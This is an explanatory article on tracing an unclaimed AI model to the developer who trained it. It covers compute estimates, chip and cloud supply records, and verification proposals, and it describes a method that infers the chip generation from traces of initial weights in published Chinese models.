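# Reconstructing who trained an AI model from compute, cloud and chip supply records

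## What it means to trace a training run to its developer

Tracing a training run means working out which firm or state body made an AI model from evidence such as chip purchases and shipments, cloud rentals, electricity use and new buildings. It is a branch of AI forensics, a young field that investigates AI systems after something has gone wrong. Most models don't need tracing because their makers publish them under their own names. Tracing is needed when a model causes harm or breaks a rule and nobody admits to having made it.

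Suppose that police investigating a ransomware attack on a hospital seize a server and find an open-weight language model on it. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the numbers that make up a trained model. An anonymous account posted the file months ago, and no company claims it. The server may lead police to the attackers, but the attackers could have simply downloaded the file. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for policing large training runs, that people can copy finished weights undetectably and use them on consumer graphics cards. To learn who trained the model, police need evidence of what other machines were doing before the file was posted.

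### What a run uses up

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. Chips process a large body of data and adjust the weights in thousands or millions of small steps. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide them among many accelerators (specialised chips such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors), which exchange results throughout the run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Cloud firms sell computation by the chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour.

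In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 study of published weights, Will DePue estimated that five recent Chinese models each took roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. A run on 2,000 chips for sixty days uses 2.9 million chip-hours. At DePue's figure of about $70,000 per chip, the hardware costs about $140 million. Epoch AI, which publishes *AI Chip Owners*, puts a data centre's total power draw at roughly twice that of its chips. If each chip is rated at about one kilowatt, the site therefore draws about four megawatts, or nearly six million kilowatt-hours over the sixty days.

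A large company could spend that much without leaving a mark in its accounts, though a small one would struggle to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and a run of 2,000 Blackwell chips would take up well under one percent of that capacity. Final training runs are also only part of what a laboratory does with its chips, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments.

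### Who stands between the chips and the developer

The developer is the firm or state body that decided on the training run and directed it. It may own neither the chips nor the building. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An investigator who traces chips to their owner will therefore often find a company that rents them to many customers.

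An unusually large number of companies are involved in the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Crusoe builds it, and the asset manager Blue Owl and an investment fund, Primary Digital Infrastructure, own part of it, according to a report in The Information quoted by the commentator M.G. Siegler. Oracle leases the site for fifteen years and rents the chips to OpenAI. TechSpot reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips and that JPMorgan would lend $9.6 billion. Someone tracing the construction contracts would find Crusoe, and someone tracing Nvidia's orders would find Oracle. OpenAI, the only party that trains models there, appears in the rental agreement. Its role is public because the companies announced it, which a developer trying to hide would not do.

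Supply records can lead to the wrong company even when nobody hides anything. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a Californian server maker, which sold them in 32 racks for about $100 million to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. PC Gamer reports that Indosat bought them after securing a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, as a client. A company in Jakarta operates the chips, and lawyers call the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's sales records need only show Aivres, because chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer.

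An investigator who tied a model to the Colossus 1 data centre would have to know the month of the training run before naming its developer. Elon Musk's company xAI built the site in 2024 to train its Grok models (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 SpaceX, which had by then acquired xAI, agreed to give Anthropic the site's entire capacity of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI continued at a separate site, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

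### The chain from model to developer

Investigators in the hospital case have to trace the model to an amount of compute, then to a type of chip, a place, a customer and finally the developer. Different people hold the records for each step.

| Link | Records that can support it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model to amount of compute | The weight file, which gives the model's size; technical papers; estimates of the training data | The developer may have used an unusually efficient or wasteful method |
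| Amount of compute to type of chip | Numerical traces in the weights; the developer's own statements | Several chips of one generation can leave the same trace |
| Type of chip to place | Sales and shipment records; satellite images; building permits; electricity records | Resale and smuggling; many sites with the same chips |
| Place to customer | Cloud contracts, payments and usage logs; identity checks on customers | The customer may be a reseller or a front company |
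| Customer to developer | Company registers; funding records; training files on the customer's storage; testimony from staff | The people who signed may not be the people who gave the orders |

Each link shrinks the candidate pool, the set of developers who, on the evidence so far, could have trained the model. The compute estimate rules out developers who could not have obtained enough chips, the chip type rules out those who had only other kinds, and so on down the table. Investigators can work through the links in any order, and a good record at one link can make up for a gap at another.

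Evidence from the training run itself is the strongest and the hardest to get. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave over their lives, lists what the training stage produces: checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way), settings, performance measurements, code and, where the developer rented the hardware, contracts, payments and usage logs. A checkpoint in a customer's storage that matched an early state of the unclaimed model would be almost enough on its own to tie the customer to the run. Techniques for such work are immature, though. On the related question of whether somebody stole a model, Staeves and colleagues judge that investigators could obtain the evidence by adapting existing methods but would need new ones to analyse it.

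Some models also have two developers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually with a small fraction of the original compute, and Shavit notes that a handful of consumer graphics cards is often enough. If the attackers fine-tuned someone else's model, the large purchases and electricity bills lead to the maker of the base model, who may have had no part in the change that made it dangerous. One weight file can hold traces of both stages. DePue found that Kimi K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, consists mostly of weights from the company's Hopper period, with a small part that matches Blackwell chips. Police would have to decide early whether they are looking for the maker of the base model, the person who altered it, or both.

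### Tracing and monitoring

Much of the technical writing that connects chips with training runs is about verification rather than tracing. In verification, a government or an international body checks that known firms or states are keeping to a rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Shavit's proposal would require extensive preparation. Software built into every AI chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. Developers would have to store a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate results, so that inspectors could match fingerprints to runs. Governments would also track every chip from the factory onwards to prevent secret stockpiles.

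Shavit assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. A chip that has spent the past thirty days on a forbidden run then has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of holding at least one incriminating fingerprint. If a firm owns 100,000 chips and put 2,500 of them on the run, a chip picked at random has a 2.4% chance of holding such a fingerprint, and inspectors who pick 96 chips have a 90% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the chips were already saving fingerprints, since they would otherwise hold no evidence, and if inspectors have a register of chips to pick from.

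Tracing starts with a model and no suspect, and depends on whatever records people happened to keep, whereas monitoring starts with a known party and equipment installed beforehand. Monitoring can also catch a run that is already over, as Shavit's inspectors could do up to a month after it ended.

Later proposals depend on the same preparation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing a party declares and checking that it has no undeclared computing. It covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months. Three of its six methods need equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for measurements such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These are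 much easier to apply to tracing, because an engineer can remember working on a run even if no equipment monitored it. How much they reveal depends on how many people were involved and how loyal they are, a point Baker and colleagues make about whistleblowers.

Investigators cannot count on having the equipment soon either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that the great majority of the methods they survey need years of development. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to spread one run over many sites. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, still list two basic tools as unsolved problems, one for checking where a chip is and one for telling from measurements whether chips are training a model or doing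 something else.

Without such preparation, the evidence that survives depends on luck and on what people routinely record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence about an AI system by how fast it disappears. The contents of a chip's memory go first, often within moments, and investigators usually have them only if somebody had already switched on recording. Training data and records of how the model was developed last longest and often reveal the most about its origin, but they usually stay with the original developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have in mind a company that has been harmed by a supplier's model and can at least write to the supplier. When nobody has claimed the model, the police are trying to identify the same developer that holds the best evidence. That pushes investigators towards outsiders such as chip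 sellers, cloud firms and electricity companies, which keep records for billing, tax or customs and have no reason to care which model was trained.

### Where an investigation starts

Sometimes investigators know the developer but not which chips it used. For example, Leo Schwartz reported on a US Commerce Department inquiry into whether firms such as Moonshot have had access to advanced American chips. When the developer is unknown, how investigators trace the training run depends on what evidence they have.

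The hospital police are fairly well placed, because they have the weights. They can count the weights to find the model's size and help estimate its compute, and they can look for traces of the chips. In Unemployment Labs' study, DePue could identify the generation of chip behind a model, but not where the chips were or how the developer got them. The weights may also contain a deliberate mark. Staeves and colleagues describe companies that make a model memorise an odd, artificial piece of data as a sign of origin. An anonymous developer is unlikely to add such a mark, but a model built on someone else's marked weights might still carry it. Comparing the model with others is of limited help, because developers seldom state which hardware they trained on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* analysed the 4,000 most-downloaded models on that platform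 in May 2026, using model descriptions, code pages and papers, and found such disclosures sparse.

If the attackers had reached the model through a website, police might have only its answers, with no weights or chip traces to examine. Those answers can give weak evidence of distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) warns against treating such attributions as conclusive, because close relatives of the source model confuse the test. Further training can also erase the signs altogether, so a negative result does not clear anyone. The operator may also have changed the model since the incident, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out. The service itself is a better lead because somebody is paying to host it, and hosting agreements and billing logs can lead to the operator, who may know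 where the model came from.

An investigator who knows only of a suspicious data centre has to follow the chain in the other direction, from the site to its customers and from them to a model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme, which sorts cases by how much of the AI system the investigator can reach, has no category for this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database of large sites, with computing capacity, power use and construction timelines estimated from satellite images and permits. Such data can rule a site out. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), an entry on a second Stargate site in Texas, estimated that the site had no computing power online in July 2026, so no model released by then was trained there. The entry also names Oracle as owner of the chips, OpenAI as user and Vantage as builder, but it draws partly on company disclosures,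 and a secret project would make none. Baker and colleagues stress that finding a data centre is much easier than knowing what goes on inside. To link the site to a model, the investigator needs the operator's customer records for the right months, and then a model whose size and release date fit them.

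## Estimating how many chips a model needed

The police in the hospital case have a weight file and want to know how many chips its maker must have used. They can estimate this in three steps:

- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- chip-hours = training compute ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600)
- number of chips = chip-hours ÷ length of the run in hours

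Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that developers split training text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed used for this arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

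Only active parameters, the ones used for a given token, count toward the compute. Most large recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so putting the total into the formula would overestimate the compute 18-fold. The number of active blocks is easy to find because it is in the settings file needed to run the model.

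### Checking the formula on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to test the method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Unemployment Labs assumes 35% utilisation, at which one chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, the run should have taken 2.64 million chip-hours.

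DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns from most of its text. That is 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips. The formula's estimate is only 1% off, partly by luck. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu give a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Utilisation was only 23% of that peak, so someone who combined the 8-bit speed with the 35% assumption would have got an estimate a third too low.

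SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) allows a check on newer chips. The Korean company budgeted about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200s to pre-train a model with 33 billion active parameters. Pre-training used 8.2 trillion tokens, so it took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the run used all the budgeted time, each B200 did about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one and a half times what DeepSeek got from an H800. The B200's peak is more than twice the H800's, so SK Telecom's utilisation was about 23% on the 16-bit measure. An investigator who assumed 35% would have estimated about 340 chips instead of 512.

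### Megawatts and rental cost

Chips of different types can be added up in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. In January 2026 it estimated that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have drawn about 1.4 megawatts. Doubling this for servers, cooling and other overheads gives just under 3 megawatts for the site.

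DeepSeek reported that the whole run, including the stages after pre-training, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At its assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Denain and Wu use prices from $1.50 to $3.00, which would give a total of $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

### When the inputs are guesses

If DeepSeek had posted V3's weights anonymously and published nothing else, the police could have read the number of active parameters from the files and perhaps worked out the chip generation from patterns in the weights. They would have had to guess the other inputs. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others at DeepSeek's real values, which give 2,048 chips.

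| Input | Real value | Guesses | Chips the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (16-bit measure) | 35% | 15% to 35% | 2,030 to 4,730 |
| Length of pre-training | 54 days | 6 weeks to 3 months | 1,230 to 2,640 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 8.2 to 17.5 trillion | 1,130 to 2,420 |
| Type of chip | H800 | H800 or B200 | 2,048 or 1,340 |

Utilisation affects the estimate most. Denain and Wu use the 15% to 35% range for pre-training on H800s, and DeepSeek was at the top of it. Their range is lower than Epoch AI's usual figure because the H800 has slower memory and slower links to other chips than the H100. Utilisation also depends on the engineers' skill, so the estimate depends on which developer is suspected. A team as skilled as DeepSeek's needs about 2,000 chips to train this model in 54 days, while a less experienced one might need more than 4,000.

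The number of training tokens is not in the weight file either. Police would have to guess it from similar models, which vary a lot. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for a model with 32 billion active parameters, almost twice as many tokens as for A.X K2, which is about the same size. Smaller models don't necessarily use less text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports 17.5 trillion tokens in the main training stage of a model with only about 3 billion active parameters. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens and calculates that other recent models' tokenizers would produce more than 15 trillion, because Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Someone estimating from the amount of text should therefore use the model's own tokenizer, which normally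 comes with the weights.

If the guesses for utilisation, length and tokens all erred in the same direction, the estimate for V3 could be anywhere from about 700 to 7,200 chips. Errors usually cancel out in part, so Denain and Wu draw random values for their uncertain inputs 50,000 times and look at the spread of the results. For V3, if each of the three ranges covers the middle 80% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the combined 80% range is about 1,100 to 4,400 chips. This range includes the true number, but its top is four times its bottom.

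Unemployment Labs' estimates for recent Chinese models are about as uncertain. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, Will DePue gives a best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips and a full range of 1,000 to 8,000. Both ends of the best estimate assume 4.3 million chip-hours, over 90 days at the low end and 60 days at the high end, so it seems to reflect only uncertainty about how long the run lasted. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full range is 250 to 4,500 chips, an 18-fold spread.

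K3's active parameter count provides another check on its chip figure. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's own paper, reports 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as Kimi K2, the compute was 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times V3's. At the speed per chip that SK Telecom budgeted for, that takes 5.1 million chip-hours, or about 2,850 chips for 75 days. This agrees with DePue's estimate, but both would be wrong if, for example, Moonshot doubled its training data.

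### What the formula leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure leaves out its earlier research and experiments, as does the formula. To estimate how large that omission can be, Denain and Wu used data from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending on computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released over a period starting one quarter later. Final training runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent between $25 million and $58 million on computing for V3, including the final run.

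A suspect that lacked the larger sum may still have trained the model, because a company that copies published methods can skip much of the experimenting. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Failed and abandoned runs are billed the same way as the successful one, so a cloud customer that used several times the estimated chip-hours is still a plausible suspect.

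Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, is harder to estimate. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which uses chips much less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu give utilisation inconsistently, as 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 1% utilisation, a stage with 3% of a model's total operations would take about as many chip-hours as everything else at 35%. This made little difference for V3, where everything after pre-training took about 4% of the chip-hours, but it could matter a great deal for newer models that rely more on reinforcement learning.

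Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, also takes computing, but not necessarily on the developer's own chips. SK Telecom used its own models and open-source ones to write some of A.X K2's data. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. If that is true, the computing for those exchanges happened on Anthropic's hardware.

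An investigator using the formula can also count the same run twice. Kimi K3.1-Pro, released in November 2026, started from the same initial values as K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with further training. Someone who applied the formula to both models could wrongly conclude that Moonshot did a second large run.

### Models known only by their outputs

If the attackers had used a closed model through a website, police would know neither its size nor its training data. Larger models cost more to run, so speed and price are clues to size, but weak ones. *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a set of SemiAnalysis tests from May 2026, found that the cost per token of running the same model differed about threefold depending on the chips and the number format. A model that looks three times as large as another may just be running on older chips.

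Police could also compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is public, but that comparison goes out of date quickly. Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2, which came out a year earlier, so a good score might reflect either a large training run or a recent method.

Estimates for closed models are imprecise even when the developer is known. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, whose weights the company has not released, Denain and Wu put the training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They could check that this estimate was reasonable because they knew Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. For an anonymous model, there would be no company accounts to check the estimate against.

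### Who had enough chips

Once police have a range of chip-hours, they can ask which developers could have used that much computing before the model appeared. The relevant months are some time before release, and Denain and Wu allow one quarter for the gap. For a model like V3, this rules out fewer developers than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in chips of Google's own design. If the world total was 15 million H100-equivalents, the owners outside the top five still had more than four million, enough for about 2,000 clusters the size of DeepSeek's.

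The ownership data are also too coarse to show who had such a cluster. Epoch AI infers ownership mostly from Nvidia's revenue, analysts' estimates of each customer's share and the companies' capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025, largely because of Meta's overall spending. Nvidia sold around 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024, so an error of one percentage point in a customer's share would be 27,000 chips, thirteen times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Epoch AI also treats Chinese buyers as one group, does not list most smaller owners separately and does not count chips smuggled into China.

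Chip ownership matters less if the developer rented. Buying 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for a run like K3's would cost $140 million to $210 million. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning and running a B200 at $1.95 an hour, so the run's 4.3 million chip-hours would cost a cloud company about $8.4 million. A tenant would pay that plus the cloud company's profit. Many start-ups could pay that much, and if they rented, they would not appear on any list of chip owners.

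The filter works better on developers whose computing is limited and known. If SK Telecom had only the 512 B200s budgeted for A.X K2, a run of 4.3 million chip-hours would have taken it almost a year. Police could then drop the company from the list of candidates for a K3-sized model, unless they found that it had rented more chips.

Moonshot would clearly remain a candidate. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had an arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 Hopper chips, though their location remains unclear. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, that many chips could do K3's estimated pre-training in a little over two weeks, if Moonshot could use them all at once. Moonshot therefore could have trained a model of K3's size without any Blackwell chips. US officials and press reports had alleged that it was using Blackwells, but according to Unemployment Labs they published no technical evidence.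 The traces in K3's weights provide some evidence for the allegation.

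## What published weights reveal about the chips

The traces in Kimi K3's weights date from before its training began. A developer must first fill a new model's weights with starting values, and their order depends on how many processor cores the chip generating them has. Some of these values remain in the published file. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, used them to infer which class of chip had created Kimi K3's starting weights. His report of 12 November 2026 describes the only known method for inferring a type of chip from a finished model.

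### Why the starting values depend on the chip

Developers start a model's weights at random values, because weights that all began at the same value would tend to change in the same way. These values come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined entirely by one number, the seed. Engineers can therefore rerun an experiment from the same point by reusing the seed.

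PyTorch, a popular software package for building AI models, can generate the numbers on the accelerator. The chip splits the work among many threads, which are streams of instructions that run side by side, and the seed determines a separate list of numbers for each thread. Each thread fills one weight, skips ahead by the total number of threads and fills another, so the number of threads determines where each value ends up.

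Suppose one chip has four threads, another has three, and both fill twelve weights using the same seed. The seed gives thread A 0.3, 1.1, −0.6, 0.8. Thread B gets −1.2, 0.4, 0.9, −0.1, thread C gets 0.7, −0.5, 1.6, −0.9, and thread D gets −0.2, 2.0, −1.4, 0.5.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
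| Three threads | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Published model | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −1.4 |

The two chips use the same threads only for the first three weights. For the fourth, the four-thread chip uses thread D while the three-thread chip starts again with thread A, and the rows don't match after that.

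The bottom row shows the model after training, which changed the first nine weights and left the last three unchanged. An investigator who has only that row knows neither the seed nor the number of threads. They can generate the lists for one seed, lay them out for three and four threads, compare both layouts with the row, and then try the next seed. With the right seed and four threads, the last three weights match exactly. With the same seed and three threads, they would have been 0.8, −0.1 and −0.9.

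The same rule works at any size. If weights, threads and list entries are all numbered from zero, a chip with T threads fills weight p with entry ⌊p/T⌋ from the list of thread p mod T (the remainder after dividing p by T). When a block of weights is large enough, PyTorch runs 2,048 threads on each Nvidia processor core, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), an explainer on the technology site Pickuma.

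| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

On this simplified account, weight number 1,000,000 in a block gets its value from thread 188,992 on a Hopper chip, thread 90,688 on a B200 or B300, and thread 66,112 on a GB200 or GB300. In a block of a billion weights, a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip with the same seed would generate the same values for only the first 270,336 weights, or about 0.03%.

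### Finding the match

Training changes most weights too much for anyone to read the layout directly from them. The main exceptions are among the rows of weights that a language model keeps for the tokens in its vocabulary. Vocabularies often include reserved tokens that never appear in the training text, and training barely changes their rows. DePue could use 469 of these rows in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 13 in Kimi K3. Other weights keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. A weight that began high tends to end up slightly higher than one that began low, and a statistical test can detect this tendency across many weights.

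DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these remains. Because a search that wide always finds something that looks like a match, DePue then tested the best combination for each model, unchanged, on weights not used in the search.

The report measures matches in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds the average for unrelated numbers. A 7-sigma result turns up by chance about once in 780 billion tries, so six trillion tries should produce around eight. DePue estimates that the best match expected by chance is about 8 sigma. For the six models with Blackwell traces, the strongest evidence ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test reached 20.

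Chance cannot explain results like these, but sigma measures only chance. A huge value would not rule out another kind of hardware that produces the same pattern, so DePue ran tests on real chips and on models whose hardware was already public.

### Six models with Blackwell traces

The six models come from four Chinese developers, and each developer had an earlier model that matched Hopper.

| Model | Developer | Released | Cores | Developer's earlier Hopper model | Test on a real chip |
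|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 148 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | B300: 445 of 469 rows identical |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 152 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | None |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 148 | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 152 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | GB200: 13 of 13 rows matched |
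| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | 152 | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 152 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | None |

The test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most thorough. DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a B300 with the seed from the search, and 445 of the 469 rows matched the published ones bit for bit. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *В 6 китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, 16 of the remaining 24 correlated strongly with the published rows, and training had partly altered the other eight. An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values, and a B300 failed. This pair of tests is better evidence than any sigma figure, because each chip succeeded on one model and failed on the other.

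DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it agreed with the developer every time. If the method were wrong one time in eight, it would get all 24 right only about 4% of the time, so its error rate is probably below one in eight. One of the 24 is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200, and the method found 152 cores.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that DePue published the checking code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the experiments. On 16 November, four days after the report appeared, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. An outside check would be useful because DePue used to work for a competitor of the four developers. It would also take little compute,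 at least for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Searching for the seed took trillions of attempts, but anyone who has it needs only a B300, an H100 and a standard copy of PyTorch.

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has no Nvidia fingerprint, which fits the company's statement that it trained the model on specialised AI chips. But a missing fingerprint is poor evidence by itself. The developer may have used other chips or software, training may have erased the traces, or the developer may have deliberately avoided leaving them.

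### From starting weights to the training run

The fingerprint shows which class of chip created the starting weights. Creating them takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does, so a company with a few Blackwells could create the weights on those chips and then train on Hoppers. Moonshot could plausibly have done this, because it reportedly had access to enough Hopper chips to train K3.

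Press reports have tended to skip the step from fingerprint to training. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned chips* (2026), treats training as the finding, and Owen notes that TechCrunch did the same. DePue's own wording is inconsistent. The report's summary explains that the fingerprint is evidence of training but not proof, but the first main finding calls the six models "Blackwell-trained".

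The inference is still reasonable, because developers normally create the weights and begin training in the same program on the same machines. The 24 known models also support it. DePue's method detects the hardware a model started on, and for all 24 the result matched the training hardware the developer had named. If developers often moved a model between chip generations after creating it, some of the 24 should have disagreed. A match does not mean that every phase of training ran on the same chips, however. Nemotron-3 Ultra's technical report, for example, names the GB200 for only one phase.

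Weights from two of the developers match both Blackwell groups. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matches 148 cores and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches 152. The small newer part of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code matches 148, and K3 matches 152. Both companies therefore seem to have used at least two kinds of Blackwell system, which makes a single borrowed test machine a less likely explanation. Knowing this could also help an investigator later, because suppliers sell these systems as separate products.

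DePue's estimates of chip numbers are much less certain than the fingerprints. Darth Sahara's article, published a day after the report, gave a figure of about 4,500 Blackwells for K3, well above the report's current best estimate.

### Chips with the same core count

A Hopper match cannot distinguish between an H800, an H200 and an H100 SXM, the version of the H100 built for large servers, because all three have 132 cores. But US export rules treat them differently. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, and Owen reports that China can now buy the H200 under conditions that include a 25% tariff. A Hopper fingerprint in a Chinese model therefore doesn't show whether the developer could lawfully import the chip it used. The report lists DeepSeek-V3 as an H800 model based on DeepSeek's own statement.

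The Blackwell matches are similarly ambiguous, because AMD's MI300X accelerator can produce the same pattern. Operators can switch off some of its processing units, leaving 148 or 152. DePue confirmed that an MI300X set up this way gives the same layouts as the two Blackwell groups.

To tell the manufacturers apart, DePue used a calculation whose results differ very slightly between Nvidia and AMD chips. The two gave different results for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published weights matched the Nvidia result for 363 of these and the AMD result for none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had shifted them slightly.

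The same test could not settle the question for the other five models, including K3. Reproducing K3's 13 rows on a GB200 showed that a GB200 could have created them, but an MI300X with 152 active units might have done so too. DePue considers this very unlikely, since the developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. The US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so the developer would still have used a controlled chip. But someone tracing the supply chain would then need AMD's sales records instead of Nvidia's.

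### Rounding differences

The AMD test works because computers round numbers after each operation, and different hardware can round at different points. The order of additions can also change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips and software packages differ in how they order and round such steps, but one fixed set-up usually gives the same result every time, so the differences can identify the set-up.

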